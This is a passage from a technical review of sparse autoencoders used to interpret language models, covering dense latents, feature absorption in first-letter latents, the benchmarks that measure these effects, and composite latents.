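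Neither penalty charges extra for frequency as such. Under L1, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens at strength 2 costs exactly as much as one that fires on 3% at strength 20. Frequency also increases the benefit of a latent. If a feature of size $s$ is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and its latent doesn't overlap with any other, then the latent removes $ps^2$ of squared error and costs $\lambda p$ under an L0 penalty, for a net gain of

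$$p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature active on 30% of tokens gives a gain of 0.18, and one active on 0.1% of tokens gives 0.0006. A dictionary of limited width therefore gains most from representing frequent features. This also holds under an L1 penalty, which raises the penalty on strong dense latents but does not rule them out.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that L0 is the sum of all firing frequencies, so it does not depend on how they are spread over the latents. For example, L0 is 50 if 10,000 latents each fire on 0.5% of tokens. It is also about 50 if 50 of those latents each fire on half of all tokens and the other 9,950 each fire on about 0.25%.

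There is some evidence that L1 training suppresses dense latents because it penalizes strong activations more than weak ones. In a 2024 comparison of SAE designs at Anthropic, Cunningham and Conerly recall an earlier experiment that replaced the L1 penalty with the tanh of each activation. Tanh levels off at 1, so a latent firing at strength 20 receives almost the same penalty as one firing at strength 2, much as under L0. The change improved the sparsity–fidelity frontier and produced dense latents. A direct test would keep the JumpReLU encoder and swap its L0 penalty for L1. In the discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers reports that this swap gives a worse frontier and guesses that it would also remove the dense latents, but says the team did not check.

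### How many there are in each design

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents in their JumpReLU study by running 10,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through each SAE and recording how often each latent fired. They compared designs at equal damage to the language model's predictions, not at equal L0. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. For all designs, the share of these latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, which also had the lowest fidelity.

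Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, and Gated SAEs had considerably more at higher L0. Gated SAEs therefore have an advantage only in the number of very dense latents. This is consistent with the L1 penalty used to train the Gated encoder's gates, which is small for latents that fire often but weakly.

Even at the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, but these dense latents account for a larger share of L0, the average number of latents active per token. Eighty dense latents, about the maximum, contribute at least 8 to L0 in SAEs whose L0 was below 100, and about 24 if they fire on 30% of tokens on average.

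Reports differ on whether people can interpret dense latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense JumpReLU latents were hard to interpret, but less so in sparser SAEs. They cite Cunningham and Conerly for a similar finding on TopK SAEs, whose dense latents were harder to interpret when many latents were active per token. Cunningham and Conerly concluded that dense latents don't seem pathological, at least in wide SAEs with a low L0. They also had an automated system explain 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs and predict activations from the explanations. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE that had a lower L0 and much worse reconstruction. This suggests that the average latent is no less interpretable in the Gated and TopK SAEs, but a sample of that size would contain few or no dense latents.

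### Removing the dense directions and training again

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, make the strongest case that dense latents come from the language model and not from the training method. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed from the activations the subspace spanned by the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents, although it should have had them if the objective created them regardless of the data. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, and the new SAE had dense latents as before. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

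The experiment shows that something in those directions causes dense latents to form, but not that each dense latent corresponds to one signal in the model. If a dense latent were a sum of many rare features, removing its direction would remove that sum too, and the new SAE would still have few dense latents. The control also matched the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance removed, and directions that are active on most tokens probably hold much more variance.

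As further evidence, Sun and colleagues report that the number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps and then stayed constant, so these latents are not left over from incomplete training. The finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because an objective that favours dense latents would also produce a stable number of them.

### Pairs that point in opposite directions

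Dense latents also have an unusual geometry. Most of them come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents whose directions are nearly opposite. Sun and colleagues measure this for latent $i$ by comparing its encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \cos\!\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)$$

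A cosine of −1 means that two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. If another latent has an encoder cosine of −0.96 and a decoder cosine of −0.95 with latent $i$, the score is the product, 0.91. Near-duplicate latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found none. Most dense latents, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and at several layers.

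A latent's activation cannot be negative, so if the language model stores a quantity along a line, positive on some tokens and negative on others, the SAE needs one latent for each side. The two latents should never fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper that appears to be an earlier version of the same work, reports that they don't. If one latent of a pair fires on 55% of tokens and the other on 40%, the pair contributes 0.95 to L0. On the remaining 5% of tokens, the quantity is too close to zero for either to fire.

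A pair therefore adds about one to L0 on every token to represent a single number. An SAE with an L0 of 50 and ten such pairs has only about 40 active latents per token left for everything else. A single latent could replace a pair if the decoder's constant term shifted the quantity so that it was always positive, but that latent would fire on every token and add slightly more to L0.

### What the dense latents track

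Sun and colleagues then tried to identify what individual dense latents represent, using Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents each. They describe six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | What it tracks | Test for membership | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
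| Context-binding | The topic that is currently active in the text | More than 75% of steering changes go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter | Last layer |
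| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Various layers |

We would expect some of these signals to be dense. Every token has a position in its sentence, and a model needs a rough measure of that position to predict a full stop. The alphabet class is similar. At layer 25, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them are dense. One latent for tokens that begin with R fires on 16% of tokens, while another for tokens that begin with "br" fires on 0.6%.

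Those 21 letter latents make up 20% of the dense latents at that layer, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. That share is ten times the 0.06% in the JumpReLU study, but the count is close to that study's maximum of about 80. The models and layers differ, and Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents in its last two layers than in the middle. Still, the similar counts suggest the share of dense latents depends heavily on the width of the dictionary.

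Sun and colleagues tested context-binding latents by intervening on the model. In one text, the two latents of a pair at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino and on a search for a buyer, and in another on healthcare and on a press conference. To check whether the model uses the pair's direction to keep track of the current topic, they had it continue texts of at least 400 tokens, first normally and then with the activation pushed towards one latent or the other. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first latent or the second, or whether this was unclear. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in judgement went the intended way, and for a pair at layer 12, 76.5% did. About half would do so if the changes were random.

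The meaning of these latents seems to depend on the text. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the example passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works like a register that holds whatever topic is current, but acknowledge that it could instead stand for some general property that nobody has put into words. Either way, a one-line description of the latent would be wrong for most texts, which is a problem for the idea that each latent stands for one concept.

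The nullspace latents have the clearest function. The last step of a language model multiplies the activation by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions hardly affect those scores even though they account for much of the activation's length. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents have more than 0.2 of their encoder direction in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three-quarters of those latents are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

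A direction that the unembedding ignores can still affect the prediction indirectly. Before the unembedding, Gemma divides the activation by its overall size (RMSNorm). A large value in the ignored direction increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else. The token scores move closer together, and the output has higher entropy, meaning the model is less certain. Sun and colleagues removed the direction of each strongly aligned latent and compared the change in entropy with that for 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents had much larger effects than the random ones, and removing one pair lowered entropy markedly. Most of that pair's effect disappeared when they froze the division at its original value, as the explanation predicts. This is direct evidence that at least one dense pair corresponds to something the model uses. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

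The evidence for the principal-component class is weaker. One pair of latents reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance. Changing the SAE's L0 or width neither removes such latents nor adds many, so they are a stable property of the activations. But they are hard to interpret, and a direction can have high variance without the model using it, as in Braun and colleagues' experiment.

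### Penalising frequency directly

If dense latents were mostly an artefact, the obvious remedy would be to charge for them. Smith and colleagues did this in a JumpReLU SAE, whose training method can handle a penalty on each latent's firing rate. They replaced the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\hat\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\hat\omega_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch on which latent $i$ fires, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency above which the extra penalty exceeds the plain L0 penalty. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the total penalty on a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens is 1% larger than under plain L0, and the penalty on one that fires on 30% is four times as large. They considered a simpler penalty on the squared frequency alone, but it barely penalizes rare latents and would narrow the distribution of frequencies from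 both ends.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, with $\omega_0$ at 0.1 and 0.01. The penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged, particularly at $\omega_0 = 0.1$. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU SAE but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had feared that the penalty might reduce JumpReLU's performance to that of Gated SAEs. It did not, so most of JumpReLU's lead over Gated does not seem to depend on having latents above 10%.

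The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. The usual average weights every latent equally and showed no clear pattern, with the JumpReLU variants slightly behind Gated and TopK. Smith and colleagues argue for weighting each latent by its firing frequency, because readers meet frequent latents more often. Their extreme example is an SAE in which most latents each detect one pair of words, and the few others reconstruct the whole activation densely. If 2,000 of 100,000 latents are dense, 98% of the dictionary is easy to explain, yet nearly all of the reconstruction comes from the unexplained 2%.

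With frequency weighting, the penalised SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Scores fell as L0 rose for nearly every other kind of SAE, but the penalised SAEs' scores began to rise beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They did not test the penalised SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing.

Their main reservation is that the penalty may only break a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting a latent this way lowers the penalty even if L0 stays the same. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens has a penalty of 1.2. Three latents that divide those tokens equally have a total penalty of 0.6, and thirty latents at 1% each have a total of 0.33, though L0 is 0.3 in all three cases. A reader of the update objected that if dense latents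 form the basis of a real dense subspace, dividing them up would move the SAE further from the model's features even as its interpretability scores improved. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible, and that they were offering the method as an idea for others to build on.

Google nevertheless used a version of it in its next public release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with one penalty that steers L0 towards a target and a second that applies only to high-frequency latents. An aggressive setting removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were slightly less interpretable. The evaluation does not include matched SAEs trained without the second penalty, so it can't show whether signals such as sentence position or output entropy became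 easier to find, harder to find or scattered over many latents.

### Real directions, arbitrary axes

There is good evidence that dense latents correspond to real directions in the model's activations. They largely disappear when the corresponding subspace is removed, and at least one pair has a known function in the model. The evidence that individual dense latents are the right units is much weaker, and there is a simple reason to expect that they often aren't.

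The sparsity objective helps to identify features only when they are sparse. An SAE can represent two signed quantities, stored at right angles, with an antipodal pair of latents for each. If both quantities are non-zero on every token, L0 is 2. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees makes each latent respond to a mixture of the two quantities, but reconstruction is still perfect and L0 is still 2, so neither measure distinguishes the correct axes from the rotated ones. If each quantity is instead present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, L0 is 0.02 with the correct axes and nearly 0.04 with the rotated ones.

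In the workshop paper, SAEs trained from different random starting points found the same dense subspace but different latents within it, as this argument predicts. Sun and colleagues similarly could not cleanly separate latents that track sentences from those that track paragraphs, and they suggest that some dense latents may be linear combinations of the model's own dense features.

Dense latents are partly signal and partly artefact. The dense directions come from the language model, but the SAE's format splits each one into two latents, which adds about one to L0, and the choice of axes is largely down to chance. Architecture affects how visible the problem is, since TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more very dense latents than Gated SAEs. However, an SAE with fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens does not necessarily represent the dense signals better.

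It is unclear how much of what dense latents represent is signal. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and expect some of the rest to be noisy sums of sparse features. Their taxonomy also comes from one family of SAEs, with one width and one sparsity level per layer. They suggest designs that set aside capacity for dense subspaces instead of forcing them into sparse latents. McDougall and colleagues do something similar in transcoders, which predict the output of a model's feed-forward layer from its input. They add a linear path alongside the sparse latents, which lowers the error at a given L0. An SAE would need a more restricted path, because it reconstructs its own input and an unrestricted path would copy it.

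## Feature absorption: general latents with gaps

Latents that fire often add the most to L0, so training favors making a general latent fire less often if this doesn't hurt reconstruction. This can happen if the general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It does not fire on "short", although the language model can identify the word's first letter. A latent specific to "short" and variants such as "SHORT" fires instead.

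The "short" latent also supplies the information missing from the silent latent. To find the model's direction for "starts with S", Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero lowered the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's contribution, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

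### Absorption compared with splitting

Feature splitting also replaces general latents with specific ones, but it does less harm. In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for tokens that begin with an uppercase L. Each latent is easy to describe, and together they cover the whole concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference using the sets of inputs on which latents fire. After a clean split, the specific latents' sets hardly overlap and together roughly match the general latent's original set. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on part of a more specific concept.

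Absorption is an incomplete form of feature splitting. If specific latents took over every case of a general concept, the general latent would never fire, and the result would be an ordinary split. In absorption they take over only some cases, which is more misleading because the general latent still looks like a detector for the whole concept.

### What the SAE saves

Suppose a parent feature is active on 30% of tokens and a child feature on a fifth of those, or 6% of all tokens. If each feature has its own latent, the two contribute 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 to L0. If the child latent also carries the parent direction, the parent latent doesn't need to fire when the child is present. It then fires on only 24% of tokens and the child latent on 6%, so L0 is 0.30. The reconstruction is the same, but the parent latent's recall has fallen to 24/30, or 80%. A TopK SAE can use the saved 0.06 for other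 features, which improves its reconstruction at the same L0. Absorption can therefore improve an SAE's position on the sparsity–fidelity frontier while making its parent latent worse.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for the L1 penalty. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of length one and at right angles, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent reads its input along $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and writes $f_1$. The child latent reads along $f_2$ and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$, the child latent fires at 1, and the reconstruction is

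$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is also exact, whatever the value of $\delta$. The average L1 penalty from the two latents is proportional to

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. In the example above, it falls from 0.36 without absorption to 0.30 with full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one, which most SAEs forbid. With the length fixed at one, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, so full absorption lowers the penalty only to about 0.325. The penalty still falls with every increase in $\delta$.

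An L0 penalty ignores how strongly a latent fires, so absorption lowers it only when the parent latent stops firing entirely. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on 12 synthetic features and showed that absorption doesn't need an L1 penalty. A parent feature was present on 40% of inputs, its child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15% of all inputs. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. But an average of 2.14 features were active per input, so separate latents could not fit within the budget of 2, while absorption needs only 1.9 active latents. The test therefore doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE with enough room would also absorb the parent. In a language model, another feature could almost always use a freed place in the budget, so the pressure to absorb remains.

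### When the reconstruction is really unchanged

Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged only if two conditions hold. First, the child feature must never occur without the parent; otherwise, the child's latent adds a parent direction that isn't in the activation. Second, the two features must keep the same relative size, because a single latent can only add their directions in a fixed proportion.

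Chanin and colleagues relaxed each condition in a small synthetic setting with four features and an SAE with four latents. When all the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), and both had a fixed size, the parent latent did not fire when the child was present. When the parent's size varied, the absorption was partial. With both features at size 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22, which implies that the child's latent supplied the other 0.78. With the parent at 0.90, the parent latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. So the parent latent fired only for the part of the parent feature that the child's latent didn't cover. In another test, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was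 alone.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) distinguishes hard absorption, where the child's activation switches the parent off, from soft absorption, where stronger child activations gradually suppress the parent. Soft absorption is probably common, because few concepts in natural text are both strictly nested and stable in relative size. It matters more to someone who uses a latent's activation strength than to someone who only needs to know whether the latent fires.

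Better optimisation is unlikely to remove absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts are hierarchical, absorbed patterns can be partial minima, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss. In one of its examples, an SAE has one latent for Border Collies and another for the three other dog breeds.

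### Finding the gaps in language models

To count gaps, researchers need a concept whose instances they can all identify. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and studied the activations at that word.

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations.
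2. Find the latents that stand for the letter. Start with the most useful one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. An uppercase and a lowercase latent then both belong to the letter, and a harmless split does not count as a gap.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent.
4. On those tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer. The measure is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters.
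5. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The result depends little on the exact thresholds. The absorbing latent typically has an effect above 6, while every other latent is well below 0.5, and Chanin and colleagues report that any lead threshold between 0.5 and 3 would also work. The rate probably understates the problem, because it excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers, and changes at the original word have little effect.

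Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Within Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. Both trends are consistent with absorption occurring because it saves activations. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that each respond to one word, and each of these can leave a gap in a letter latent. At a lower L0, fewer latents are active at once, so saving one activation matters more.

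The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, but the best L0 differed between letters. Absorption can cause low recall, but so can a high threshold, which makes a latent miss weak cases. The fourth and fifth steps are therefore needed to show that another latent has taken over the letter.

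Gaps also make editing unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gives by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. Even in the best SAEs, the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others, as expected if the letter latent were not responsible for every word.

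### The revised score in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues changed the measure so that it would work at every layer and include partial absorption. When they inspected cases by hand, they found that in some SAEs most absorption involved a weakened main latent, several absorbing latents, or both. Their version drops the test of the latents' effect on the model's answer. It uses only the probe direction $p$, which has length one. For each token, it computes how much of that direction the letter's main latents contribute ($M$) and how much other latents contribute ($B$):

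$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad B = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If the probe classifies the token correctly and $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component along $p$, the token's absorption score is

$$\frac{B}{B + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. For example, if the activation has a component of 10 along the S direction, and the main latent contributes 6 and others contribute 3, the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. The original method would have recorded no absorption because the main latent fired. If the main latent does not fire and another contributes 8, the score is 1. Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over all single-token words that the probe classifies correctly, and report one minus that average, so higher is better.

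The revised score is more sensitive but less specific. Its definition includes a minimum contribution and a minimum similarity to the probe for absorbing latents, but the benchmark sets these to 0 and −1, which excludes almost nothing. Any active latent whose decoder direction overlaps with the letter direction counts towards $B$, even if it has nothing to do with the word's spelling. The score therefore measures how widely the letter's direction is spread over the dictionary, which can have causes other than absorption. More latents are active at a higher L0, so chance overlap should raise the score. In the benchmark, absorption falls as L0 rises, so this bias can't explain the trend.

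### The newer encoders absorb less than ReLU

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Absorption was worse at low L0. It also worsened with width in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary and showed only a slight decline. They found the same width trend in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained all their own SAEs on the same number of tokens, so the widest may have been further from fully trained, which could explain part of the effect.

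ReLU had the worst absorption scores of the flat-dictionary designs. Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did better, and so did p-anneal, a ReLU design whose penalty starts as L1 and gradually becomes closer to a count of active latents. P-anneal consistently had less absorption than Gated, although Gated recovered more of the language model's loss. At an L0 below 100, only ReLU was behind p-anneal on the frontier. A design's position on the frontier therefore does not reliably predict how much it absorbs.

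Absorption predates the newer encoders, and the ReLU design they replaced scores worst on it. The L1 penalty may be part of the reason, because it rewards partial absorption, which SAEBench counts. Shrinkage could also worsen ReLU's score. A shrunken main latent contributes less than the full letter direction on nearly every token, so nearly every token qualifies for a non-zero score, even if the latent has no gaps. Nobody has separated these effects in the benchmark, so the reason for ReLU's last place remains unclear.

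Better encoders can still lead to more absorption indirectly if researchers use the gain in fidelity to lower L0 or train a wider dictionary, because both changes make absorption worse. At the same L0 and width, the newer encoders are an improvement.

### Remedies that keep a flat dictionary

The simplest remedy is to raise L0, but letter latents then fire on too many words. The best-known design change is nested training. Several other methods keep the dictionary flat and change the training data, the loss or the encoder instead.

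Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model reads it, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to disrupt patterns of words that usually occur together, so that the SAE can't use them to merge a general feature into a specific one. They tested the method on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, and reported one of SAEBench's absorption scores, where 100 means no absorption.

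| Model | Training text | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

At an L0 of 20 on Gemma, masking cut absorption from 9.2% to 5.4%, while explained variance fell only from 53.5% to 53.1%. At L0s of 80 and 160, the masked SAEs were slightly worse. On both models, raising L0 from 20 to 40 helped more than masking did. On Pythia, masking half of the tokens raised the score further, to 89.6, but lowered explained variance from 72.2% to 69.5%.

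Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested only Matryoshka SAEs. They present their method as independent of the architecture, and nothing in it requires nesting, but its effect on an ordinary TopK or JumpReLU SAE is unknown. It is also unclear why masking should help with first letters. Masking can change which words occur near each other, but "short" begins with S in every context, so masking can't separate the two features. The improvement may instead come from masked positions needing few latents. The SAEs share a budget of active latents across each batch, so masking would leave more for the other tokens, much like a higher L0.

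Other methods add a penalty to the loss. OrtSAE discourages latents from having similar decoder directions, which should make it harder for a "short" latent to carry the S direction. *C2R* (2026) instead penalises the latents' activations across many inputs, but tries to spare rare features, which a uniform penalty could destroy. It reports further improvements from combining the two.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces KronSAE, which changes the encoder so that a latent can fire only if two simpler units are both active. On Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values from 8 to 64, KronSAE had less absorption, both partial and full, than the baselines. The hypothesized explanation is that requiring two active units limits how completely one latent can take over from another.

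### Are first letters typical?

Nearly all of the evidence on absorption in language models comes from spelling, where conditions are unusually favourable to absorption. A word always begins with the same letter, so the word's feature always implies the letter's feature. The relative size of the two features is probably also more stable than for abstract concepts, since both depend mainly on the word itself. Instances of a concept such as sarcasm vary in strength and context, so absorption seems more likely to weaken the general latent's activation than to stop it from firing.

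A simple cost model by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, suggests another reason why spelling may be an extreme case. In their model, each child feature is the sum of a shared parent direction and a residual of its own with size $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. An SAE can use one latent for each active child, which costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty and gives an exact reconstruction. Or it can use one parent latent, which costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper if

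$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.3$, a parent latent starts to give a lower loss at a $\lambda$ of 0.6 when two children are active and 0.4 when four are, but it never does when only one is active. Spelling is the single-child case, because a token has only one first letter and is usually only one word, so the child's latent can carry the parent direction without increasing the loss. Several children can be active together for broader concepts, such as the topics of a passage, and a shared latent may then lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the children collapse into the parent, so their results are not directly comparable with the gaps in a letter latent.

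They tested the model on families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. For each family, they compared how well the dictionary matched the shared direction with how well it matched the individual members' directions. On families they had not used to develop the test, this difference followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groupings of nouns did not reproduce the result. Hierarchies of meaning therefore affect which directions an SAE learns. However, the test uses decoder directions, not latent activations, so it doesn't measure how often a "fruit" latent is silent on "apple".

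*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) covers more kinds of hierarchy, with 242 word beginnings, 93 geographic categories and 499 categories of organisms. It counts a category as recovered if some latent detects it with an F1 score above 0.6. For some initial letters, the best latent's score first fell and then rose as the dictionary grew. This complicates the finding that width makes absorption worse, although the two measures differ. In the widest dictionaries, a new latent may detect the letter well even if others still carry part of the letter's direction.

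Even within spelling, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption rates varied widely from letter to letter, so an average over 26 letters is only a rough guide to any one concept. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. This limitation is most serious where absorption would do the most damage, as with bias and deceptive behaviour, which Chanin and colleagues mention as things a latent might have to detect reliably. Neither has an equivalent of a spelling rule that would reveal the cases a latent has missed.

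## Composite latents: several features merged into one

A composite latent represents a combination of features that can occur separately, such as "red triangle" in a model with independent directions for colours and shapes. Unlike absorption, composition does not require a hierarchy in which a specific feature implies a general one. It also differs from mixing, where a latent takes in part of a correlated feature because the SAE has too few latents, or too low an L0, to represent that feature separately. Composition instead uses latents that the SAE has to spare.

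### Why combinations pay

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct every object perfectly with two active at a time (L0 = 2). Nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same with only one active (L0 = 1). For example, if the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each feature has size 1, the latent for a blue square has the decoder direction (blue + square)/√2 and fires at √2, so its output is exactly blue + square.

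The incentive to merge features depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Merging the two features halves an L0 penalty, and in a TopK SAE it frees a slot for another latent. It reduces an L1 penalty only from 2 to 1.41, because the composite latent fires more strongly. SAEs that penalize or cap the number of active latents should therefore have a stronger incentive to form composites than ReLU SAEs.

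The two features don't need to keep the same relative size. If the colour has size $a$ and the shape has size $b$, the composite latent leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$. Under an L0 penalty, it still gives a lower loss than two separate latents if

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2} < \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and features of sizes 1 and 0.5, the composite leaves an error of 0.125, less than the 0.4 it saves in sparsity penalty. It has the lower total loss until the sizes differ by about 0.89.

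Width is the main constraint on merging features. With $n$ attributes of $m$ values each, separate latents need a width of $nm$ and have an L0 of $n$, while full composites, with one latent for each combination of values, need a width of $m^n$ and have an L0 of 1. For four attributes with ten values each, this means 40 latents at an L0 of 4 or 10,000 at an L0 of 1. Merging the attributes in pairs takes 200 latents at an L0 of 2. Ten such attributes would need ten billion full composites, so a real SAE has room only for the common combinations.

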